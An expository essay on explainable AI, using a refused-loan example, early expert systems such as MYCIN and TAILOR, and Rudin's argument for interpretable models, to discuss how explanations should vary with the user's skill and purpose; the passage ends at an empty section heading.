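# What kinds of explanation AI systems should give, and how the answer depends on the user's skill

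## Forms of explanation and kinds of user skill

Researchers disagree about what an AI system should give a person who asks why it produced an output. Some favour a model simple enough to read. Others favour a ranking of the inputs that mattered, a change to the inputs that would have altered the output, a plain-language account, or evidence that lets the person check the output without understanding the model. They also disagree about whether beginners need less explanation than experts or a different kind.

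The problem arises because engineers now rarely write down the rule that turns a system's inputs into outputs. Instead, they choose a general type of model and let a training procedure adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit past cases. A large neural network has billions of these numbers, and nobody, including the engineers, can follow how they all combine. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make such systems understandable to people.

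Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that there is no consensus even on what constitutes an explanation. Karimi (2026), in a separate paper also called *Position*, writes that "The only consensus on how to achieve explainability is a lack of one." A common working definition, which appears in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025), is information about what influences a model's decision. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) is stricter and requires an explanation to contribute to understanding in some target group, so whether a sentence counts as an explanation depends on who will read it.

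### A refused loan

A small case makes the differences easier to see. A lender scores every applicant by a fixed rule:

score = 2 + 0.5 × income − 1 × debt − 1.5 × late payments

Income and debt are in units of $10,000, and the lender approves scores of 0 or more. An applicant with an income of $40,000, debt of $20,000 and two late payments scores −1, so the lender refuses her. The loan officer who handles her application and the engineer who built the model also have a stake in the refusal. Many real credit models are far more complex, but this rule is visible, so anyone can check an explanation against it.

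The lender's rule is an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation, but definitions differ on who that person is. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) counts a model as directly interpretable if most of the people who receive it can understand it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) applies the word to models that someone well versed in machine learning could understand in principle. An applicant who last used a formula at school may not be able to follow a model that meets only the second definition. *TED* (2018), on teaching AI systems to explain themselves, similarly notes that equations may suit a statistician but be useless to a person without technical training.

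If the lender had used a large neural network, nobody could read the reasons for the decision directly from the model. The applicant would depend on a post-hoc explanation, which a person or program produces after the fact. These explanations take several forms. A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it pushed the output up or down. Compared with a blank application, her late payments lowered the score most, her debt lowered it less, and her income raised it. The choice of comparison can change these numbers a good deal, as discussed in the case for feature attributions. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. For example, the lender would have approved her with one late payment instead of two. A contrastive explanation answers "why this outcome rather than that one?", so its content depends on the alternative the person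 has in mind. An example-based explanation shows similar cases and their outcomes. A rationale gives reasons in ordinary language, such as "your recent late payments outweighed your income". Some researchers would leave out the model and show the evidence itself, which here is the entries in her credit file.

Authors classify these forms of explanation differently. In *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) distinguish contrastive ("why-not") explanations from counterfactual ("how-to") ones. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* classifies both counterfactuals and similar cases as contrastive.

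The same form can serve the three people quite differently.

| Explanation form | What the applicant gets | What the loan officer gets | What the engineer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring rule itself | Every step from her figures to the refusal, if she reads formulas | The lender's policy in one line, to set against the officer's own judgement | Confirmation that the lender is running the rule the engineer built |
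| Feature attribution | The part of her record that hurt her most | The part of the file to examine first | A check that each input pushes the score in a sensible direction |
| Contrastive explanation | Why the lender refused her and approved a colleague on the same salary | Why the model refuses a case the officer would have approved | Why this version of the model refuses someone the last version approved |
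| Counterfactual explanation | A change that would have brought approval | How near the case is to the line, and what to advise her | Where the boundary between refusal and approval runs near this applicant |
| Example-based explanation | The news that similar people fared similarly | How similar borrowers repaid | Whether past data hold enough borrowers like her |
| Rationale | A reason she can read without help | A sentence to pass on to her | Little, until someone checks it against the rule |
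| Evidence | Credit-file entries she can dispute | The same entries, to verify | A check that the right data reached the model |

Designers have made similar pairings, but they do not all agree on who should see similar cases. Arya and colleagues give them to the loan officer, who can look at comparable people to judge whether a recommendation is sound. The demonstration in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a follow-up on the same software, shows how similar customers repaid. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) assigns comparison with another applicant to the AI engineer and finds little value in it for the applicant. Designers agree more about counterfactuals. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, expect a refused applicant to prefer one that points to something she can do, and expect it to be less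 useful to a data scientist looking for a bug. All of this is reasoning about imagined users, and Wortman Vaughan and Wallach warn, from their own experiments, that intuitions about what makes a model understandable can be wrong.

### One refusal or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for a single output, and a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. The lender's rule lowers every applicant's score by the same 1.5 points for a late payment, so anyone who understands the weights behind one refusal can understand the others. In a neural network, a late payment might matter a lot for one borrower and hardly at all for another. An accurate explanation of one refusal could then mislead the loan officer about the next applicant.

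The applicant mostly wants a local explanation, which covers a single case. Arya and colleagues imagine a bank executive who needs a global explanation because she cares little about any one customer and wants assurance that the model generally bases its recommendations on sound factors. Designers often prefer local explanations for beginners because they seem less overwhelming, though Mohseni and colleagues also cite research in which people used many local explanations to work out how the whole algorithm behaved. A loan officer who reads thirty explanations a day has the chance to do this, unlike an applicant who reads only one.

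### Faithful and convincing

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful. Suppose the lender's software sends the applicant a letter that gives her two recent job changes as the reason for the decision. She may well believe it, since lenders care about steady employment. But the letter is false, because the rule has no term for employment.

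Researchers call an explanation plausible if it is convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because an explanation can persuade people to accept a prediction whether or not the prediction is correct.

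Rationales are the most prone to this problem. Arya and colleagues describe a method that learns from explanations written by past loan officers and produces new ones in the same language. A loan officer would find these easy to read. But Jacovi and Goldberg's general warning about text generators trained on human explanations seems to apply here too, because such training rewards sounding like a loan officer and does not guarantee a true description of the model's calculation.

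An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to how the system reached its verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text to explain its verdict on that text. It highlights random meaningful words when the verdict is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the words more persuasive, so they would follow the system more often when it was right and perform better, even though the highlights had no connection with how it reached its verdict. Asking people to rate faithfulness doesn't work either, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

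An explanation of a complex model probably can't be perfectly faithful, because an explanation short enough to read must leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, instead of rejecting a method over one counter-example. That seems right, though a lender should be able to say how large the omissions are.

### Three things called skill

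"Skill" covers at least three separate things, although papers on explanation describe novices and experts as two ends of one scale. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject the decision is about, here lending. Machine-learning expertise is knowledge of how engineers build AI models and how those models fail. Experience with the particular system is knowledge gained by working with it, such as which applications this lender's model rejects and where it tends to go wrong.

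A loan officer might have twenty years in lending and have worked with the model since the lender installed it. The officer knows that a missed phone bill is a weaker warning than a missed mortgage payment and can often predict the model's decision, but does not know how to train a model. The engineer could rebuild the model in an afternoon but may know almost nothing about lending and may never have seen the model used on a real customer. The applicant might be an accountant with a fair grasp of credit, or a statistics teacher who can read the scoring rule faster than the officer, but she is new to the system. If the lender replaces the model, the officer keeps the domain expertise but loses much of the benefit of having worked with the old one.

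Much of the friction in practice comes from the mismatch between the first two of these people. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani et al., 2025) describes engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have been transparent. The domain experts who receive the list want to know why one variable outranks another, what would happen to the prediction if someone intervened, and whether the data can be trusted under all conditions. Cutting the list from ten variables to three would answer none of these questions, which is some reason to think that the officer and the engineer need different kinds of explanation, not just different amounts.

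Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, break up the single scale further by distinguishing formal knowledge, practical knowledge of using tools, and personal knowledge from lived experience. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. On this view the applicant is more than a novice, because she may be the only one who knows that one of the two late payments was the bank's own error. Suresh and colleagues also observe that expertise in one area can affect how people approach another. Medical staff with no training in AI expected the model to be imperfect because of their experience with other clinical technology. A person's needs may also change with repeated exposure to a model, even if their job stays the same.

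Some recent evidence suggests that even fairly similar kinds of experience should be measured separately. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model explained the charts that XAI tools produce. Participants who used AI more often in everyday life gained somewhat more trust from the added explanations. Those who had used XAI tools more often reported a smaller gain in understanding, with a correlation of −0.23. That correlation is weak, and trust and understanding were both self-reported, but a single measure of "AI experience" could have hidden the pattern. Researchers still know little about how domain knowledge combines with AI literacy, a general grasp of what AI systems can do and how to use them. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026), each might make up for a lack of the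 other, strengthen the other, or weaken it, depending on the task.

### What the explanation is for

Skill alone does not determine which explanation a person needs, because the same person can want explanations for different reasons. Suresh and colleagues list seven objectives, including complying with regulations and finding out how a company uses one's data. The disputes over explanation forms mostly concern four goals: debugging the model, deciding whether to follow its advice, contesting a decision, and learning.

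The engineer usually wants to debug the model, but the loan officer may be the one who notices that it counts the same late payment twice. To decide whether to follow a model's advice, users need to spot the cases where it is likely to be wrong. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe a teacher-evaluation system whose rating of one teacher changed dramatically from one year to the next. The system relied only on students' test scores, and school administrators who knew that could have trusted it less.

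*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, is a real case about contesting a decision like the refused applicant's. A mobile operator refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit company told her little more than that it had given certain data about her equal weight. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value the company assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also thought she should receive a list of scores from the same rule over the surrounding year so that she could verify the result. The EU court focused instead on what an ordinary person needs to understand and challenge a score. According to its own summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely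 communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The company must describe the procedure so that she can understand which of her data it used and how, and it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Górski goes further than both the expert and the court and asks for a justification of the decision by legal and social norms, because an account of the model's inner logic leaves open whether the refusal was acceptable.

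Learning is the goal that explanations most easily fail to serve. Suresh and colleagues mention someone who hoped to learn what makes a good surgeon from a model that predicts surgeons' performance. A trainee might likewise study the lender's rule to learn about lending, but the factors that change the score don't necessarily make people repay. *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks* (Zhou and Danks, 2020) gives a medical example in which a symptom can change a diagnostic system's output even though removing the symptom would not cure the disease. A faithful explanation of the model can therefore teach the trainee something false about lending.

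The same explanation can be useful for one goal and useless for another. Moshkovitz and colleagues use counterfactuals about age as their example of an explanation that is faithful but practically useless, because nobody can act on it. Górski imagines a 55-year-old applicant who learns that the lender would have approved someone of 50 or younger, and notes that knowing the model discriminates by age gives the applicant an argument in court. Both are right, because the explanation can help the applicant challenge the decision even though it can't help them qualify for the loan.

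Mohseni and colleagues found that machine-learning researchers tend to evaluate explanations with numerical tests, while researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use technology, run experiments with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a user study. These figures are rough, since the team checked only 25 of the classifications by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but the gap is too large to be explained by classification errors. One group can therefore show that an attribution method passes its faithfulness tests while another shows that the method doesn't help loan officers make better decisions, and each may think it has refuted the other.

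Karimi instead argues that the quarrels persist because researchers neglect the true causal model of the system and the world around it, which would answer every question about data, model and decision. Karimi proves that such a model would suffice, but only after defining a complete answer as one that matches it, so the proof shows less than it seems to. The loan case is another reason for doubt, because everybody can see exactly how the lender's model works and it is still an open question what to tell the applicant. Zhou and Danks argue that the answer depends on people's goals: someone who can change only the inputs needs to know which inputs make a difference, someone who uses the system needs to know what it does and when it works, and only someone who wants to alter its workings needs to know how it works. But *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review that reaches back to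 the earliest explanation systems, found that old and new ones alike generally ignored their users' goals, knowledge and skills. Most of them justified what the system was doing at the moment, though most users may have wanted help predicting what it would do next.

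## How expert systems first adapted explanations to users

Research on explanation in AI began with expert systems, programs that gave advice by applying handwritten rules. The rules were close to English, so a program could print the ones it had used, which counted as an explanation in the 1970s. By the early 1980s, several people who worked on these programs had decided that this was not enough, and that what was missing depended on the reader.

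### Rule traces

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to help doctors identify serious infections and choose drugs for them. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It found the rules that could meet that goal and checked their conditions using other rules or the doctor's answers. One rule identifies bacteria as *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8, if they are round and test negative on the gram stain, a laboratory dye test.

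Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, set out the idea behind MYCIN's explanations: if a rule adequately shows why the program took an action, explaining the action can simply mean printing the rule. In one of their consultations, MYCIN requests whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program displays a rule trace, which in shortened form runs:

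```
Goal:     find the category of the organism
Known:    gram-negative, rod-shaped, grows with or without oxygen
If:       the patient did not catch the infection in hospital
Then:     Enterobacteriaceae, certainty 0.8   (Rule 37)
```

Asking WHY a second time moves up a level and shows that Rule 3 uses the category to identify the organism. The HOW command moves down a level, showing that the finding about oxygen came from Rule 27 and the gram stain came from the doctor's own answer to question 11.

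Every line of this trace matches something the program did, so it is faithful in a way few explanations of modern models can be. A doctor could still learn little from it. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, give the example of a blood infection with *Pseudomonas* bacteria, for which MYCIN's first choices are all pairs of drugs. The rule omits the reason for using two drugs, which is that they strengthen each other's effect. A specialist already knows this, but a student sees only a list of drug names.

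Traces could also contain too much detail. MIT's Digitalis Therapy Advisor adjusted doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) reproduces the program's account of how it checked one patient's thyroid function. The program added the thyroid condition to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of this was bookkeeping that the computer needed and a doctor would do without thinking. The account did not make clear that the program was about to lower the dose.

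### Justification and strategy

In the spring of 1979, Swartout sat with medical students and fellows as they used the Digitalis Advisor and recorded the questions they asked aloud. Some asked about the program's method, such as how it calculated a target level of the drug in the body. Others asked what its terms meant. One user could not tell whether "stable" kidney function included function that was stable but abnormal. Users also asked for the reasons behind the program's actions. When one asked why it recommended a temporary reduction, Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program could not have given this explanation itself. Swartout did not formally analyze the recordings, so they show that users asked such questions but not how often.

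The program did not contain the medical reasons for its steps because it could run without them. Swartout compares this to baking a cake successfully without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. The programmer had used the reasons to write the code but had not included them in it.

His remedy, a system called XPLAIN, had a second program write the advisor and record its reasons. This automatic programmer combined causal facts, such as that low potassium can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, with general principles, such as giving less of a drug when something in the patient makes the drug's harmful effect more likely. The result was a step in the advisor that checked potassium and lowered the dose if the level was low. When a user asked why the program asked for the potassium level, XPLAIN traced the step back to its principle and facts, then printed that low potassium and digitalis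 both push the heart towards the same dangerous rhythm. If the user then asked about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium, because it kept track of what it had already explained.

In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey reached a similar view after trying to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The justification is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. Doctors who followed such rules often struggled to justify them, since the intermediate steps are the same for every patient and experts don't need to go through them each time. Students need the steps to remember the rule, and anyone needs them to know when to break it, such as when the infection might kill the child and stained teeth matter less.

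Clancey also wanted programs to explain their strategy, meaning the order in which they pursue possibilities. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order in which people had entered them, so if it asked about alcoholism before steroids, there was no medical reason for a student to find. The order of conditions within a rule could have a reason, though. In one rule, MYCIN established that the patient had meningitis before considering whether it was bacterial, moving sensibly from the general to the specific. But the rule's author had expressed this only by putting one condition above another, so the program could not explain it. NEOMYCIN, Clancey's reworking of MYCIN, stated the strategy separately in general instructions, such as pursuing common causes before unusual ones.

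Justifications, once added, have no natural end. Explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds, though most readers only need to know that the drug stains teeth. Clancey argued that where to stop depends on the purpose of the explanation and on what the learner already knows, and that an explanation satisfies people once it connects with something familiar. The right explanation therefore depends partly on the reader, and a program could take this into account only if it had some description of the reader.

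### Choosing steps by level of expertise

Wallis and Shortliffe, whose work first appeared in 1982, built a prototype with a very simple description of this kind. The user enters a level of expertise from 1 to 10. The people who build the system give each concept in its medical knowledge a score for complexity and another for importance. They need both scores because a complex detail can be essential in one disease and beside the point in another. The program also sets an upper limit on detail, normally two points above the user's expertise. It then constructs an explanation as follows:

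1. It traces the causal chain that links the two things the user asked about, and always keeps both ends.
2. It keeps the concepts whose complexity lies between the user's expertise and the detail limit.
3. It adds any other concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's expertise.
4. It joins up what remains, so that if A causes B and B causes C, and B has dropped out, the user reads that A causes C.

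If a link between two concepts is too complex for the user, the program adds a short stored text about the mechanism. A user who asks for more detail raises the limit by another two points.

Their main example is the question of how hyperparathyroidism, overactivity of the glands that regulate calcium, causes kidney stones. The table shows what the program includes in its explanation for a user at level 3, for the same user after they ask for more detail, and for a user at level 6.

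| Step in the chain | Complexity | Importance | Level 3 (range 3–5) | Level 3, more detail (3–7) | Level 6 (6–8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule | 9 | 1 | No | No | No |
| More active osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone | 8 | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Too much calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
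| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Calcium-based stones | 2 | 3 | No | No | No |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A user at level 3 learns that the gland disorder raises calcium in the blood and that this causes stones. For a user at level 6, blood calcium is too elementary to fall within the range, and the explanation includes it only because its importance of 8 is two points above the user's level.

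For more expert users, the program adds advanced steps to its explanation and drops elementary ones. By the same rules, a user at level 10 would get no intermediate steps, only the statement that hyperparathyroidism causes kidney stones. That is less than the beginner gets, and it seems a poor answer for a specialist who wants to check the reasoning. The program uses expertise as a proxy for what the user wants to know, but an expert may well ask about something familiar to see whether the program has it right.

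The single rating is also crude because a heart specialist may know little about hormones. Wallis and Shortliffe suggested separate ratings for different areas, and wanted the program to correct its estimate when a user asked about something it had assumed they knew, but they left both for later. They also did not test the prototype on doctors. Experience with MYCIN suggests that people may not bother with such settings, since its users could add a number to the WHY command to get a summary of several rules at once but seldom did.

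### Amount or kind

Every version of the kidney-stone explanation uses links from the same causal chain. In *Description Strategies for Naive and Expert Users*, Cécile Paris (1985) questioned whether including more or fewer links was the right way to adapt an explanation to the user. If experts need a different kind of information from beginners, changing the amount of detail won't provide it.

To find out how human writers describe devices such as telephones, Paris compared about fifteen examples each from adult encyclopedias, junior encyclopedias and school textbooks. She classified each sentence by its purpose, such as listing parts, giving a property or stating a cause. The adult encyclopedia entries mostly listed an object's parts and then described each in turn. The junior entries mostly explained what happens when the object works, and mentioned parts as they came up in that explanation.

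The junior entries differed from the adult ones in more than length. In the entries on the telephone, readers assumed to be beginners get more detail about the mechanism than those assumed to be experts. The adult entry explains in a single clause that the vibrating diaphragm changes the resistance of some carbon granules. The junior entry takes several sentences to explain that sound pushes the diaphragm in, which presses the granules together, so electricity flows more easily and the current grows, and that the process then reverses.

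Paris's explanation is that readers differ in what they can work out for themselves. Someone who knows the field can infer from a list of parts how they work together, so spelling out the process would waste their time. A beginner can't make that inference and needs the process explained.

In *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise* (1988), Paris describes TAILOR, a program that writes both kinds of description. Its two accounts of a microphone, slightly condensed here, differ as follows:

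- For an expert: a microphone is a device that changes sound waves into current. It has a disc-shaped aluminium diaphragm, clamped at the edges, and a doubly resonant system that broadens the response. The system consists of a carbon chamber and an air chamber.
- For a beginner: when a person speaks into a microphone, sound waves hit the diaphragm and make it vibrate. As the sound grows stronger, the diaphragm springs forward and squeezes some granules. This lowers their resistance, so the current increases. As the sound weakens, the diaphragm springs back and the current falls.

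No cut to the expert's version would produce the beginner's, because the beginner's consists almost entirely of events that the expert's leaves out.

TAILOR could also combine descriptions of parts and process. It used a list of the objects and basic ideas, such as electricity, that the user already understood, rather than a rating from 1 to 10. TAILOR began with an object's parts if the user knew the object, something of the same general type, or at least half of the object's functionally important parts. Otherwise, it began with the process. It repeated this check for each part it came to.

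Suppose a user understands loudspeakers but not microphones, and wants a description of a telephone. The receiver is a kind of loudspeaker, so the user knows one of the two main parts, and TAILOR starts by listing components. When it reaches the transmitter, which is a kind of microphone, it switches to explaining how sound from the caller's mouth becomes a varying current. It then returns to the list and describes the receiver in one sentence. For one type of telephone, TAILOR could produce eight different descriptions depending on what the user knew. Tracking which parts a user understands represents skill better than a single number does, since most people know some things about a subject and not others.

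The evidence behind TAILOR is weaker than its design. Paris studied what writers do and said she had not examined how well the texts work for readers. Junior encyclopedias are also written for children, who differ from adults in more than what they know about the subject. She later added two car manuals, one for professional mechanics and one for novices, and found the same division, which helps because adults presumably use both. But a mechanic needs to know a car's parts in order to repair it, so the difference between the manuals may reflect goals as well as knowledge. Paris set goals aside, though she recognised that someone buying an object needs different information from someone repairing it. TAILOR also had to be given its list of what the user knew. *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations* argued that a good explanation requires a model of the individual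 whenever users differ in knowledge, goals or preferences, and found that most expert systems had neglected this.

### Experiments with professionals

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems*, Ye and Johnson (1995) tested the types of explanation that came from the work on MYCIN. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing. The explanations gave a trace of the system's reasoning, a justification or its overall strategy. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and justification changed their attitudes most.

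That result supports Swartout and Clancey on what professionals find missing from a trace. The experiment measured the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions, so it does not show that they made better decisions. Ye and Johnson expected the result to hold in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to check. A persuasive justification for a wrong conclusion would also do the most damage in those fields.

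In *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999), Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the experiments done so far, most of them on expert systems and similar programs. They concluded that people use explanations when something looks wrong, when they want to learn, or when they lack a specific piece of knowledge the task requires. People ignore explanations that take too much effort to get, which is consistent with users ignoring MYCIN's numbered WHY command. Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommended making explanations specific to the case and showing them automatically where this would not be intrusive.

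They also expected explanations to be more persuasive when based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim rests on data, a general rule connects the data to the claim, and backing supports the rule. A MYCIN trace supplies the data, the rule and the claim but omits the backing, which is roughly what Clancey called justification.

Arnold and colleagues (2006), in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, compared users with different levels of skill. They gave a working system to 64 insolvency professionals at partner or manager level and 82 more junior ones, whereas earlier studies had mostly used simulated systems. The system offered explanations both while users entered information and after it made a recommendation. Novices made more use of declarative explanations, which give facts and definitions, while experts made more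 use of procedural ones, which show how the system reached its result. Experts who used explanations given after a recommendation were more likely to follow it.

This study is better evidence than the encyclopedias that skill changes the kind of explanation people want, because the participants chose their own explanations. But it doesn't support TAILOR's pairing of process with beginners and parts with experts, since here the experts looked for procedure and the novices for facts. The tasks probably account for the difference. Someone learning what a telephone is needs to know how it works, while a senior insolvency professional already knows the terms and wants to check the reasoning. The study doesn't show whether people chose the explanations that helped them most. Newer experiments on understanding and preference address that question more directly.

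### What learned models took away

All these designs depended on people having written down the program's reasoning. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* describes the first generation of explanation systems as attempts to put a program's internal goals and strategies into words. A neural network has no list of rules or named goals to translate. Wallis and Shortliffe could rate the complexity and importance of the steps between a gland disorder and a kidney stone because each step was a medical concept. The numbers inside a network seldom correspond to anything a doctor could rate this way.

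Clancey later remarked that a more accurate label for MYCIN's rules would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." When he rebuilt the system as NEOMYCIN, he could spend many hours asking the people who wrote the rules what they had meant. Swartout could recover the reasons for a step because whoever wrote the step had needed them. With a learned model, there is often no such reason to recover, because nobody wrote the steps.

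When rule-based programs adapted an explanation, they selected from steps the program had really used or from knowledge that experts had supplied, although the rules often omitted the medical reasoning behind them and their order was sometimes accidental. Swartout contrasted such explanations with "canned text", which a programmer writes in advance and stores beside the code. Because a programmer can change the code without changing the text, nobody can guarantee that they agree. A post-hoc explanation of a learned model has the same weakness. A language model can now estimate a user's level from the conversation and reword an explanation to suit, which neither TAILOR nor the kidney-stone program could do, but rewording doesn't make the explanation more faithful to what the model computed.

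## The case for models that people can read directly

No one can produce a MYCIN-style trace of a large neural network, but a court or a lender may not need a neural network. Some researchers think serious decisions should be made with an interpretable model, whose calculation is itself the explanation and therefore accurately shows how the model reached its result.

The best-known defence of this view comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). A black box, in her usage, is a model that is either too complicated for anyone to understand or secret. Her argument runs as follows:

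1. A post-hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model perfectly it would be the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. Many different models usually fit the same data about equally well.
3. A large collection of good models probably includes one that people can read, so choosing a readable model often costs little or no accuracy.

She concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use the readable model and stop trying to explain the other kind.

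### Three rules for predicting arrest

Her main example predicts whether someone leaving jail or prison will be arrested again within two years. This is the whole model:

```
If       age 18–20 and male                    predict arrest
else if  age 21–23 and 2–3 earlier offences    predict arrest
else if  more than 3 earlier offences          predict arrest
else                                           predict no arrest
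```

A 22-year-old man with two earlier offences meets the second condition, so the model predicts arrest. With one earlier offence, he would meet none of the conditions. A reader can object that the model predicts the arrest of every 19-year-old man, even one with a single offence, but would not predict the arrest of a 19-year-old woman with the same record. A judge can also see that the list leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and can weigh that separately.

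The list looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it in data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by cutting the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take impossibly long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them unseen. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

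Rudin compares the list with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and its formula is a trade secret. The two are similarly accurate on the Florida data. With that many inputs, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error if clerks mistype 1% of entries.

Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be readable if the company published it. The Florida result therefore shows that a secret model had no advantage over a public one, but it is weaker evidence about complexity. For the claim about complex models, she relies on other studies of re-offending, in which standard machine-learning methods and readable ones were about equally accurate.

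### Whether a post-hoc explanation must be wrong

Rudin states the first premise too strongly, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. In her own example, a lender refuses anyone who has a short credit history and a bad past account, or at least four bad past accounts, or a recent missed payment along with a high share of accounts in arrears. There could be hundreds of such conditions. An applicant who meets the third needs to hear only that one, which fully accounts for her refusal even though it leaves out the rest of the model.

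That lender's model is readable, so anyone can confirm that the condition is in it. This is much harder with a black box. Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user usually can't tell which cases those are. But some partial statements about a black box are easy to check. For example, anyone who can run the model can confirm that one fewer late payment would have changed its output.

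Rudin also argues that an explanation can match every prediction and still misdescribe the calculation. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a model that uses only age and criminal history could produce the same pattern. Rudin does not claim to know that COMPAS ignores race. She objects that ProPublica's approximation couldn't show whether it does, while publishing the formula could. This is the most persuasive part of the premise, and it applies whenever people judge an explanation only by how well it reproduces a model's outputs.

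### Many good models

The statistician Leo Breiman named the second premise the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same killing. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, illustrate it with loan data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. FICO had released the data for a contest in explaining black boxes, and the organisers assumed that no readable model would be accurate enough. The models had to predict who would default:

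| Model | Correct predictions | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 69.7% | No |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | No |
| Boosted trees (a weighted sum of many decision trees) | 72.3% | No |
| Single decision tree with seven end points | about 72% | Yes |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs) | 73.1% | With patience, as there are 23 inputs |
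| Two-layer additive model (a score for each group of inputs, then a total) | 73.8% | Yes |

Results varied by two or three percentage points from one test sample to another, so most of these differences mean little, and the readable models performed no worse than the others.

However, equally accurate models can make their predictions for quite different reasons. When the researchers scrambled one input, an outside estimate of the borrower's risk, the boosted trees' error measure rose by 18% and the additive model's by 1%. A refused applicant could therefore get a different explanation, though still a true one, depending on which model the lender chose. Rudin and colleagues welcome this variety because experts can pick the model that fits their knowledge or treats groups most fairly. The variety is also another reason for trainees not to learn about lending from a model.

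Some mathematics supports the step from many good models to a readable one. Suppose that every complex model has a simple counterpart that makes nearly the same predictions. If the good models are numerous and differ widely, some of these simple counterparts must also be good. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives assumptions under which this can be proved. As a practical test, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms on the data. If they perform about equally well, a simple model may well match them.

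Rudin and colleagues expect this to happen most where outcomes are noisy. Loan defaults are noisy because nobody can know today exactly who will lose a job next year and default. Arrests and many medical outcomes are similarly hard to predict. A complex model trained on such data tends to memorise chance patterns in the sample, so the modeller has to simplify it anyway.

The argument has two gaps. In the mathematics, "simple" means something like a decision tree with few branches, but people may still not understand a small tree if its inputs are obscure. A good simple model can also exist without anyone finding it, because the search is often computationally hard and older algorithms do it badly. Rudin admits that readable models take more computing and more expert time, and that many organisations have no one trained to build them.

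### Where readable models lose accuracy

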